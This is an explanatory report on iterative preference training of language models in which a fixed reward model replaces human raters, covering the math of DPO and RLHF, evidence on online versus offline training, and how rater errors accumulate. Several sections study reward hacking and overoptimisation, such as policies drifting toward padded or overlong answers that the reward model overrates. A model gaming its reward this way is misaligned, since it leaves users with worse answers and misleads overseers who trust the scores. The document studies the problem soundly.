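# Preference training in a loop where a reward model replaces human raters

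## What is the loop, and what does the reward model replace in it?

Preference training is one of the later stages in making a chat assistant. A developer first trains a language model to predict text from a very large corpus, then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers to instructions, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training adds a comparison between passable answers, which neither earlier step includes. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a person or an automated system picks the best one, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like it more likely. When people pick the answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

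Developers often repeat this in rounds, since every adjustment changes what the model writes. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many teams have a second model do the picking. This reward model learns from people's earlier choices to predict what they would prefer. If no new human labels come in after that, the rounds form a closed loop in which one model writes, the other grades, and the only human judgement is what went into the reward model before the loop began.

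### From comparisons to a trained policy

Researchers call the language model under training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt x, the policy defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over all possible answers y. Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Comparisons are popular because it is much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

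The developer still needs a number for each answer, and the usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden quality r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the gap between them:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher wins 95%. As in chess ratings, only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt doesn't change these probabilities. Real preferences don't fit the formula perfectly, but *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), whose training recipe appears below, treats it as a useful approximation.

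Nobody can observe r, so the developer fits a reward model to estimate it. This is usually a copy of a language model with a new last layer, one that outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word. Training minimises the average, over all the preference pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The loss is close to zero (0.05) when the winner leads by three points and large (3.05) when it trails by three.

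The resulting reward model is a usable but far from perfect predictor of human preferences. *Llama 2* (2023) reported that Meta's helpfulness reward model picked the same answer as the human labeller 81% of the time when the labeller had called one answer significantly better. When the labeller had called the difference negligible, agreement fell to 55%, barely above chance. The average over that test set was 63%.

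With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to score well without straying too far from where it started:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the answers the policy writes. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the SFT model. It measures this distance by Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

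This problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so the probabilities add up to one. The objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). Because a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, π_opt is the optimum.

The best policy is the old one with every answer reweighted by the exponential of its score divided by β. At β = 0.1, an answer that scores half a point above its rival gains a factor of about 148 in relative probability. The factor is the same whether the half point reflects quality or a mistake by the reward model.

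Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless. The traditional way round it is a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which creeps towards the optimum by sampling and scoring. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rearranging the solution gives the score in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

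The awkward Z(x) depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula one score gets subtracted from another for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is the reward-model loss from above with the policy's own log-ratio in the place of r:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(winner)/π_ref(winner)] − β log[π(loser)/π_ref(loser)] )

The developer can minimise this loss directly on preference pairs, without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. DPO still needs labels showing which answer in each pair is preferred. In Rafailov and colleagues' outline, people label a fixed dataset once.

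### One round, step by step

Iterative DPO repeats the procedure on new answers. Dong and colleagues' version is a good example because they released the data and code. They first trained a reward model on a mixture of open preference datasets. Each round then went as follows.

1. Sample. The current policy writes several answers to each of 20,000 prompts, half at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7 (a higher temperature gives more varied text). The paper gives eight answers per prompt in one passage and sixteen in another.
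2. Score. The reward model gives every answer a number.
3. Pair. The highest-scoring answer becomes the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. The rest go in the bin, and so does the pair if its two answers are identical.
4. Train. The new pairs join those from earlier rounds, and DPO runs on the whole pool. The policy carries on from its latest weights, but the reference policy stays the original SFT model.
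5. Repeat with the updated policy.

Dong and colleagues ran three rounds on a total of 60,000 prompts. The last step of their method is to pick the policy in the series that performs best on a validation set.

The answers in step 1 are on-policy, meaning that they come from the model under training. The loop collects new answers in each round because training changes the policy so much that a dataset collected at the start will contain hardly any of the answers it later gives. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from Anthropic's 2022 assistant, in which the trained policy gave its answers, on average, more than e^25 (about 70 billion) times the probability that the starting model gave them.

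In the older version of the loop, a person carries out steps 2 and 3 by reading two new answers and picking one. That choice can serve as a training label for the policy. It also goes into the reward model's training data, so the reward model learns about the kind of answer the policy has only just started to write. In Dong and colleagues' loop, the reward model labels the answers for the policy, but no human choices are added to its own training data, so nobody corrects it when it is wrong about a new answer.

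Replacing the human rater with a reward model also changes how strongly the loop selects among answers. A person compares two answers, but a reward model can rank all sixteen, and the policy then trains on the highest- and lowest-ranked answers. Based on the larger of the paper's two figures, ranking them all takes 320,000 scores a round.

### Four set-ups

Papers in this area use words like "online", "iterative" and "self-improving" loosely, and results from one arrangement may not carry over to another. The rater is whatever labels the new answers, and it helps to distinguish arrangements by what happens to the rater between rounds.

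| Set-up | Who labels the answers | What happens to the rater | Closed loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offline training | People, once, before training starts | Nothing; there are no further rounds | No |
| 2. Fixed rater | A reward model, every round | Nothing | Yes |
| 3. Self-trained rater | A reward model or the policy itself, every round | It trains on its own labels or the policy's | Yes |
| 4. Human-refreshed rater | People, or a reward model that people keep correcting | It trains on fresh human labels | No |

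The original DPO recipe trains offline, and Dong and colleagues' loop uses a fixed rater. Self-rewarding language models, in which a single model writes and grades the answers, use self-trained raters. The oldest arrangement is the one in which humans refresh the rater.

In this report, "closed" means only that no new human labels enter the loop. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), uses "closing the loop" more broadly, for any training of the policy on its own fresh answers, whoever grades them. By that definition, a loop in which humans keep adding labels is also closed. Ordinary reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model also counts as a fixed-rater loop, with very short rounds, since the policy writes and trains on new answers at every step.

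Some systems fit more than one category in the table. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Wang and colleagues summarise, a model used a list of written principles to produce the harmlessness labels, while people still provided the helpfulness labels.

### Seven years of people in the loop

The loop in which people keep supplying new comparisons came first, and its inventors had already tried leaving the human out. Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 to train simulated robots and Atari players. While the agent acted, a contractor compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and a reward model was refitted to the comparisons collected so far. The agent was trained to maximize the reward this model predicted. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough, and about 900 comparisons, given in under an hour, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

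In one test from the same paper, all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, and the labels came from the task's true score instead of a person. Performance was poor, and on Pong the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, which produced endless volleys. The reward model had captured part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to arrive during training and not all in advance. A game with simulated labels is weak evidence about chatbots, but nearly every large project since has reported the same problem.

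In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of training data in that range. To address this, about once a week they had crowdworkers compare answers from the best current policy, mixed these comparisons with the old data, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They worried that RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, so they deployed several snapshots at once to keep the data diverse.

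To test whether fresh data helped, rather than just more data, the researchers trained two policies on equal-sized datasets with identical settings. One dataset held about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of answers by early models. The other was an even mixture of that data, comparisons of answers selected by an early reward model, and comparisons from the weekly loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Because people judged the results, this is one of the better pieces of evidence for fresh labels. The final reward model agreed with people on 74% of the early comparisons but only 67% of those from the weekly loop, so answers became harder to tell apart as they improved.

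The idea was also used outside chatbots. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers ran two cycles of the same kind with an agent that builds towers on request in a virtual room, starting from 55,000 episodes with human instructions.

Meta ran this process on a large scale for *Llama 2*. Its contractors produced over a million comparisons in weekly batches, and the team trained five successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Meta said it labelled the latest model's answers before training each new version because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it isn't exposed to them. Even with fresh labels, the third version, which was trained only on samples from the second, got worse at writing rhyming lines, so the team brought back the best samples from all earlier versions.

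*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six more rounds of this, with new human preference annotations in each. The reward model was trained on all the human comparisons to date and picked the best of 10 to 30 sampled answers for supervised fine-tuning. DPO ran mainly on the most recent batches of preference data. So a reward model was already doing much of the grading within each round, and people provided new comparisons between rounds to update it.

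### Why close the loop?

Replacing human raters with a reward model mostly saves money and time. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. Judging two long answers about tax law or a software bug takes longer than judging a one-second clip of Pong, and it requires someone who understands the subject.

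Nathan Lambert describes how teams now buy such judgements in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF. A contract of around $500,000 counts as small. Delivery might take six weeks, in weekly batches, and the buyer can expect to throw away a good share of the early ones. Labellers for mathematics or code have to be booked weeks ahead. These constraints make it hard to keep the data on-policy, because a team that isn't ready to use a batch when it arrives ends up with labels on answers from a model it has already replaced. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review, also calls repeating the loop with human raters effective but expensive and time-consuming.

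People outside large companies have little choice but to use a reward model. Dong and colleagues write that human feedback is "extremely expensive in practice" and that the open-source community usually cannot afford it, and they present their reward model as an approximation to the human labeller they would ideally have had. Reusing other people's data instead of buying it is also hard. Lambert notes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. An already trained reward model needs only computing time and scores responses immediately.

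### Who labels the answers now?

Post-training reports from the past year suggest that human comparison now happens earlier in the process. People still supply the judgements, but often years before training and for a different project, and a reward model applies them during training.

NVIDIA, for example, has reused old human labels to train a new policy. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a reward model on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences it had already published, together with votes from the public chatbot-comparison site Arena and some synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same data to train its own reward model, which compares every pair of answers the policy writes to a prompt.

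In *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model in eight stages without commissioning any new human annotation. The last stage is still called RLHF, although any human feedback in it is indirect. The team put the stages whose rewards are hardest to game first. They saw a real risk of gaming in the preference reward, which comes from a judge scoring open-ended answers, so they ran that stage last to shorten the policy's exposure to that reward.

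Other teams use no grader for part of their data. *Olmo 3* (2025), a fully open model, combines two sources of DPO pairs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a GPT model judged 125,000 pairs, while another 125,000 automatically treat a 32-billion-parameter model's answer as the winner and a 0.6-billion-parameter model's answer as the loser. No human labeled these 250,000 pairs. The dataset also includes 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on a preference set from the same project, again with the larger model's answer as the winner. This is offline training without human raters, but it is not a loop because there is only one batch of data.

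Another group avoids preferences altogether. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning only on tasks where a program can check the answer, partly to keep reward-model noise from dominating training. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, teams working on checkable reasoning and on agents often skip preference tuning. Program checks don't work for tasks such as creative writing or health advice, where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses these tasks, noting that human annotation is expensive and learned reward models are easy to exploit. In its method, a model compares answers against changing written criteria, so this approach also requires no new human labels.

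Despite this evidence, some developers may still collect new human labels as the loop runs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that production systems keep updating both their preference data and their reward models, but not how much of the new data comes from people. The companies that can afford fresh labels publish the least about them, and Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

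## Why can a model improve on labels that contain no new human judgement?

In a closed loop, the only human judgement behind the labels comes from the comparisons used to train the reward model. Yet a policy trained on those labels usually turns out better than one trained offline, by running DPO directly on the same comparisons. In online training, the policy keeps writing new answers and training on the labels they get.

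### The information argument

The puzzle comes from the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. It says that computing something from data can't add information about the source of the data. Let H stand for what people prefer, D for the comparisons they gave, W for the pretrained weights, and L for the new answers with their labels. The developer computes L from D, W and some random sampling, so

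I(H; L) ≤ I(H; D, W)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Sampling more answers doesn't get round this, because randomness by itself carries no information about people, as *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar limit for Fisher information, a measure statisticians use: a synthetic sample never contains more of it than the original sample, and may contain none.

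*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under two assumptions, fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy against it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. The assumptions are that the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of preferences, and that training always finds the true optimum. Under these conditions, using a separate reward model gives no advantage.

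The inequality does not apply to some loops, because their reward model adds information from elsewhere. Dong and colleagues trained their reward model on many open datasets, so it could easily improve a policy that had seen only one of them. The puzzle arises only when both routes start from the same comparisons.

The inequality also doesn't account for limits on computing power. A sudoku grid with just enough numbers to determine the solution contains all the information in that solution, but filling in more squares makes it easier to solve. Swamy and colleagues use this comparison, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues more generally that computation can create structure that a learner with limited computing power can use. So the inequality doesn't rule out a gain, but any gain has to come from better use of what was already in the comparisons and the weights.

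### Does the gain survive a fair comparison?

One well-known early result is less puzzling than it looks because the labeller was a larger model than the policy. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model choose between pairs of fresh answers from the policy during DPO training. On a summarisation task, human raters preferred this online policy to the offline one 64% of the time and the offline one 8% of the time; the rest were ties. The policy was the extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2, and the labeller was the large version. With an extra-small labeller, the online policy won only 36% of its comparisons with offline DPO, against 82% with the large one, as judged by another model, Gemini Pro.

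Most of the advantage therefore seems to have come from the bigger model's knowledge. The test isn't quite like for like, because the small labeller was prompted rather than trained on the human comparisons that the offline policy used. Still, *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) similarly attributes almost all the benefit of AI feedback to the common practice of using a strong model such as GPT-4 to give the feedback and a weaker one such as GPT-3.5 to write the examples for supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers worked better than the existing AI-feedback methods.

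Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They relabelled four public datasets with a gold rater, an 11-billion-parameter reward model that stands in for the human so that researchers can measure true quality. The offline policy trained on those labels, while the online policy trained against a 770-million-parameter preference model that had learned from the same labels. At an equal KL distance from the SFT model, the online policy generally did better, and its best result was higher on all four datasets, though only slightly on two. The result is more convincing because the researchers tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method.

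Swamy and colleagues found the same in later tests, which used real human comparisons of summaries for training and GPT-4o to judge the final policies. Online and offline training used the same starting model, optimiser and settings. In online training, the policy wrote 25 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst. The online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the offline policy's, whether training used all the human data or only a small fraction. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, even though the reward model had been trained on only the same comparisons.

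*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown. A 7-billion-parameter gold rater replaced the human, both to label the data and to judge the results, and the policy had 2.8 billion parameters. Offline DPO had an average win rate of 63.3% against the SFT model's answers and the preferred answers in the dataset. Iterative DPO reached 41.2% after one round, 61.8% after two and 72.7% after three. It trailed offline DPO until the third round, probably in part because each round used only a third of the prompts.

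### Training on the policy's current mistakes

One explanation is that a policy can pick up a bad habit during training that none of the old preference pairs penalise, such as ending every summary with a question. Sampling from the current policy adds examples of the habit to the training data. If the reward model scores them low, training on its labels can make the habit less common.

Tang and colleagues tested whether more varied data would let offline training catch up with online training. They saved every answer and label from an online run and gave them to an offline run in random order. The offline run hardly improved, except on one dataset. They also trained the SFT model offline on pairs written by the finished online policy. These answers were much better than the SFT model's own, but the resulting win rates stayed low. Pairs that included at least one answer from the SFT model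 worked better. Answers seemed to help most when they were close to what the policy would write at that moment.

This doesn't hold for every method. When Tang and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with imitation of the winning answer, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, the shuffled data also closed much of the gap on two of three tasks. So part of the effect may come from how small models respond to losses that train them to make one answer more likely and another less likely.

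Swamy and colleagues doubt that on-policy sampling fully explains the improvement, because the labels still come from a reward model trained on the old answers. When they nearly tripled the on-policy data by adding prompts, the policy barely improved. But another of their experiments fits the on-policy explanation fairly well. They had the SFT model write all the original pairs and GPT-4o label them, so the offline data was already on-policy for the SFT model. Online training from the SFT model then did no better than offline DPO. It helped only when it started from the policy that offline DPO had produced, which by then wrote different answers from the SFT model.

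*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) also gives a mathematical example in which the policy has one adjustable parameter. Offline DPO settles at a value between 0 and 2, while online DPO reaches the limit of 4 and earns more true reward. Standard RLHF does no better than offline DPO in this example, so it supports sampling fresh pairs but not adding a reward model.

### Is a separate reward model a better judge?

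A policy trained with DPO is also an implicit reward model, because the log-ratio in the DPO loss gives every answer a score. An explicit reward model is a separate network with its own scoring layer. If the explicit model ranks new answers more accurately than the implicit one, its labels could improve the policy even though they contain no new human judgement.

Zhang and colleagues sampled between 2 and 16 answers to each test prompt and had both kinds of model pick the best and the worst. The explicit model was more accurate at every sample size. They then ran the loop with each model as the rater, along with a method they call preference distillation.

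| Training method | Does the policy write new answers? | Source of the preference signal | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | Gold rater's labels on the original pairs | 63.3% |
| Preference distillation | No | The same labels, mixed with the explicit model's probabilities | 68.0% |
| Iterative DPO, implicit rater | Yes | The policy's log-ratio | 66.8% |
| Iterative DPO, explicit rater | Yes | The explicit model's choice of winner and loser | 72.7% |
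| Iterative distillation | Yes | The explicit model's probabilities | 74.3% |

Distillation keeps the old pairs but changes what the policy learns from them. Ordinary DPO treats every winner as a certain winner. Here the developer first fits an explicit model to the comparisons, and then trains the policy towards the target

target = α + (1 − α) · p

where p is the explicit model's probability that the labelled winner really is better. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary DPO. With a lower α, a near tie pulls on the policy less than a clear win.

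Going by the table, the loop with an implicit rater closes 37% of the gap between offline and iterative DPO, and the better rater accounts for the other 63%. Distillation closes half of the gap without the policy writing any new answers, so on-policy sampling can't explain that gain. Zhang and colleagues describe distillation as comparable to iterative DPO, which is fair for their test on a larger model, Mistral-7B, but generous for these numbers. Distillation does train faster, taking 1.55 hours compared with 2.67 for iterative DPO.

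Zhang and colleagues think the implicit model does worse, given the same data and underlying network, because it is too flexible. They trained both kinds of model on randomly assigned labels, where there is nothing to learn. The implicit model memorised the labels almost perfectly, while the explicit one did no better than guessing. The runs lasted only three passes over the data, so an explicit model might still memorise the labels with longer training.

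*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific reason. An implicit model scores an answer by the probability of its exact words, so raising one answer's score may not raise a paraphrase's score, and may even lower it. An explicit model scores an answer from the network's internal representation of it, and paraphrases tend to have similar representations. In tests on six language models, the explicit versions usually did better on paraphrased or translated answers, but the implicit versions did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

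A policy that ranks answers more accurately doesn't necessarily write better ones. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly and the online policies ranked less than half correctly, yet the online policies wrote better answers.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Dong and colleagues conjectured a broader explanation, that reward models usually generalise better than policies. Swamy and colleagues developed the idea and tested it. In their example of a maze, you can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, but to produce one you need to know the right direction at every point. If preferences follow a fairly simple rule, a limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn the rule but far too few to learn good writing directly. Training against the reward model then turns the rule into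 a policy, using computing power instead of more human labels.

If online training helps because judging is easier than writing, it should stop helping on tasks where the two are equally hard. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two such tasks. In one, the summaries were only two words long and GPT-4o supplied the preferences. Online training added about one percentage point at most. In the other, online training added nothing. The true score in that task was ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. A perfect judge would need to have memorised every reference summary, so it could also write perfect summaries by copying them.

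Razin and colleagues found a problem with part of this explanation. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. The implicit model, which is also a text generator, judged 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it couldn't produce any valid routes. An implicit model can therefore learn to judge without learning to write, so the difficulty of writing can't be the general reason why it judges badly.

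That leaves the results on two-word summaries and ROUGE-L unexplained. Razin and colleagues' account might cover them too. Two words leave little room for paraphrase, and ROUGE-L rewards exact wording, so a judge that relies on exact words would lose little on either task. Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would distinguish between the two accounts. There is good evidence that the judge is better, but still little evidence about why.

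### The rater's knowledge sets the limit

All three explanations require the reward model to have learned something true that the policy did not learn from offline training. To test what happens when the reward model has learned very little, Zhang and colleagues flipped some of the gold rater's labels before training. With 30% flipped, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% flipped, offline DPO scored 37.6%, while iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, getting worse each round as the reward model produced more bad labels.

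A weak rater can improve a stronger policy as long as it can recognise the better of two answers, even if it couldn't have written that answer itself. Guo and colleagues used the extra-small PaLM 2 to label answers from a larger version, and the resulting policy beat offline DPO in 59% of comparisons on a helpfulness task, compared with 89% when the large model did the labelling. Once the rater can't judge the remaining differences between answers, the policy can learn only the rater's mistakes from its labels.

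## How do a fixed reward model's errors build up over rounds?

A fixed reward model makes the same mistakes in every round, and each round makes the policy more likely to write answers that the reward model scores highly, whether or not they deserve it. When enough of the mistakes favour the same kind of answer, the loop ends in overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data but not elsewhere. An overoptimised policy can score highly even on prompts it has never seen, but a high score no longer means the answer is good.

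### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true value plus an error. The error is random if the model overrates one answer about mortgages and underrates another about sourdough for no reason that carries over to other prompts. If it overrates long answers on every subject, the error is systematic, and the policy can raise its score on any subject by writing longer answers.

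Every preference pair adjusts the same weights, so training averages the reward model's errors across prompts. Random errors push the weights in unrelated directions, so over the 20,000 prompts that Dong and colleagues used in each round, averaging shrinks their typical effect by a factor of √20,000, or about 141. A bias towards length pushes the weights the same way on every prompt, so averaging doesn't shrink it. Even if the bias is only a tenth of the size of the random error on any one prompt, it is about 14 times larger in the average.

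A fixed reward model's errors cancel across prompts but not across rounds, because the model gives the same answer the same wrong score every time. A second pass over the same prompts therefore doesn't produce new, independent errors that could offset the first ones.

A moderate number of random mistakes in the comparisons used to train the reward model is also fairly harmless. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter gold rater label 300,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on the labels. In one version, they added noise so that 33.6% of the labels contradicted the gold rater's ranking. The best achievable true reward still grew with the number of comparisons along a curve of the same shape, though the fit was slightly looser. This noise was milder than the 33.6% figure suggests, because it mostly flipped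 labels on pairs that were nearly tied. Flipping labels regardless of how close the answers are does more damage, as in Zhang and colleagues' test.

Bias toward longer answers is the best-documented systematic error. Dong and colleagues had their SFT model write several answers to each of 2,000 prompts and correlated reward-model scores with answer length. The average correlation was 0.06 for their own reward model and 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, an earlier one. Some correlation may be justified, since longer answers are sometimes better. But the trained policy wrote significantly longer answers than the SFT model, and Dong and colleagues suspect that the reward model's length bias is the cause.

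Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* that after three rounds without a length penalty, their policy's answers were about four times as long as the starting model's and contained "meaningless repetition".

### Picking the best and worst answers selects for error

Most loops add to the problem by choosing extremes. An answer can come top of sixteen because it is good, because the reward model overrates it, or both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the split. If the true value v and the error e are independent and both follow bell curves, the expected true value of an answer with score s is

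E[v | s] = mean(v) + (s − mean(s)) · Var(v) / (Var(v) + Var(e))

When the two variances are equal, half of any lead in score is real and the other half is error.

Suppose the true value of an answer and the reward model's error each have a standard deviation of one point. If the policy writes two answers, the winner leads the loser by 1.6 points on average, of which 0.8 is true value and the rest is error. If it writes sixteen and the developer pairs the best-scored with the worst-scored, the average lead is 5.0 points, of which 2.5 is true value. Pairing the extremes of sixteen answers raises the share of correct labels from 75% to about 99%, but it also roughly triples the error in each pair.

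Most of that error cancels across prompts if it is random, but if part of it correlates with length, training on the pairs pushes the policy more strongly toward longer answers. UltraRM's scores have a correlation of 0.19 with length. Assuming normal distributions again, the winner is on average longer than the loser by about 0.2 standard deviations when the policy writes two answers, and by about 0.7 when it writes sixteen.

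*S-SPPO* (2026) still uses a fixed reward model, PairRM, which has only 0.4 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, it samples five answers per prompt and pairs the one PairRM scores highest with the one it scores lowest. PairRM also selects the checkpoint that goes forward to the next round, so a checkpoint whose answers it overrates has an advantage.

Selecting for normally distributed error, however, can't explain why true quality falls. In the formula, expected true value always rises with the score, though by less than the score does. Gao and colleagues make this point about their own experiments, in which true quality did fall. They conclude that either the errors weren't normally distributed or something besides noise contributed to the fall.

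### The reference policy decides how far errors can go

The reference policy largely determines what carries over from one round to the next. If the developer leaves it at the starting model π_0, every round has the same objective and therefore the same ideal optimum, π_0 · exp(r/β) / Z. Later rounds can bring the policy closer to that optimum.

Now suppose the developer resets the reference to the latest policy before each round. Writing ∝ for "equal up to the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one", the ideal policies are

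π_1 ∝ π_0 · exp(r/β)

π_2 ∝ π_1 · exp(r/β) = π_0 · exp(2r/β)

π_T ∝ π_0 · exp(T · r/β)

The last line equals the result of a single round with a fixed reference and a penalty of β/T, so ten rounds at β = 1 end up where one round at β = 0.1 would. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves a related result, that every round of iterative DPO with a reset reference moves the policy closer to the optimum implied by its rater, which is the wrong optimum if the rater is wrong. With enough rounds, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answer, however small its initial probability, as long as it wasn't zero.

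Real training doesn't follow these formulas exactly. One round of DPO on a finite set of pairs usually stops short of the optimum, so even a policy with a fixed reference can keep drifting for several rounds. The formulas also assume that the labels reflect how much better one answer is. Most loops label the higher-scoring answer the winner regardless of the margin, so DPO can always lower its loss by widening the gap between winner and loser. The learning rate and the number of steps then limit how far the policy moves as much as β does.

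### A worked example

Suppose a policy gives three types of answer, and the reward model has one systematic error, a liking for padding.

| Type of answer | Starting probability | True value | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Padded | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Bad | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The reward model scores good and bad answers correctly but overrates padded answers by one point. It still correctly ranks good and padded answers above bad ones. If β = 1, the reference is reset every round, and each round reaches its ideal optimum, then after T rounds the probabilities of good, padded and bad answers are in the ratio 0.6e^T : 0.1e^(1.5T) : 0.3.

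| Round | Good | Padded | Bad | Mean score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 68.6% | 18.8% | 12.6% | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 65.8% | 29.8% | 4.4% | 1.10 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 56.4% | 42.2% | 1.4% | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 33.0% | 66.9% | 0.1% | 1.33 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 3.9% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 1.48 | 0.52 |

In the first two rounds, training mostly removes bad answers, so both the score and the true value rise. By round 2 only 4.4% of answers are bad, and removing the rest can add little. But each round still multiplies the odds of a padded answer over a good one by e^0.5, or about 1.65, so after round 2 padded answers mostly replace good ones. From round 6 the policy is worse than it was before training.

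The reward model's error was the same size in round 1, when training helped, as in round 10. A developer who sees only the mean score cannot tell that training should have stopped at round 2.

With a fixed reference and β = 1, the ideal policy would match the round 1 row in every round. It would miss the small gain in round 2 but avoid all the later losses. With a fixed reference and β = 0.1, the ideal policy would match the round 10 row from the start, so a fixed reference helps only if the penalty is strong enough.

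A rarer flaw takes longer to spread. If padded answers had started at one in a million, they would have overtaken good ones only after about 27 rounds at β = 1. Some recipes run only three rounds, but they can use a much smaller β. Liu and colleagues, for instance, chose β from values between 0.01 and 0.1. On this score scale, three ideal rounds at β = 0.1 have the same effect as thirty at β = 1, which is enough for the padded answers to overtake the good ones.

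### Which recipes reset the reference?

Dong and colleagues always use the SFT model as the reference, while Liu and colleagues reset the reference to the latest checkpoint every round. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (SPPO, 2024) also builds each policy from the previous one, but its exponent uses an answer's chance of beating the current policy instead of a fixed score. That chance changes every round, so the β/T formula describes SPPO only loosely.

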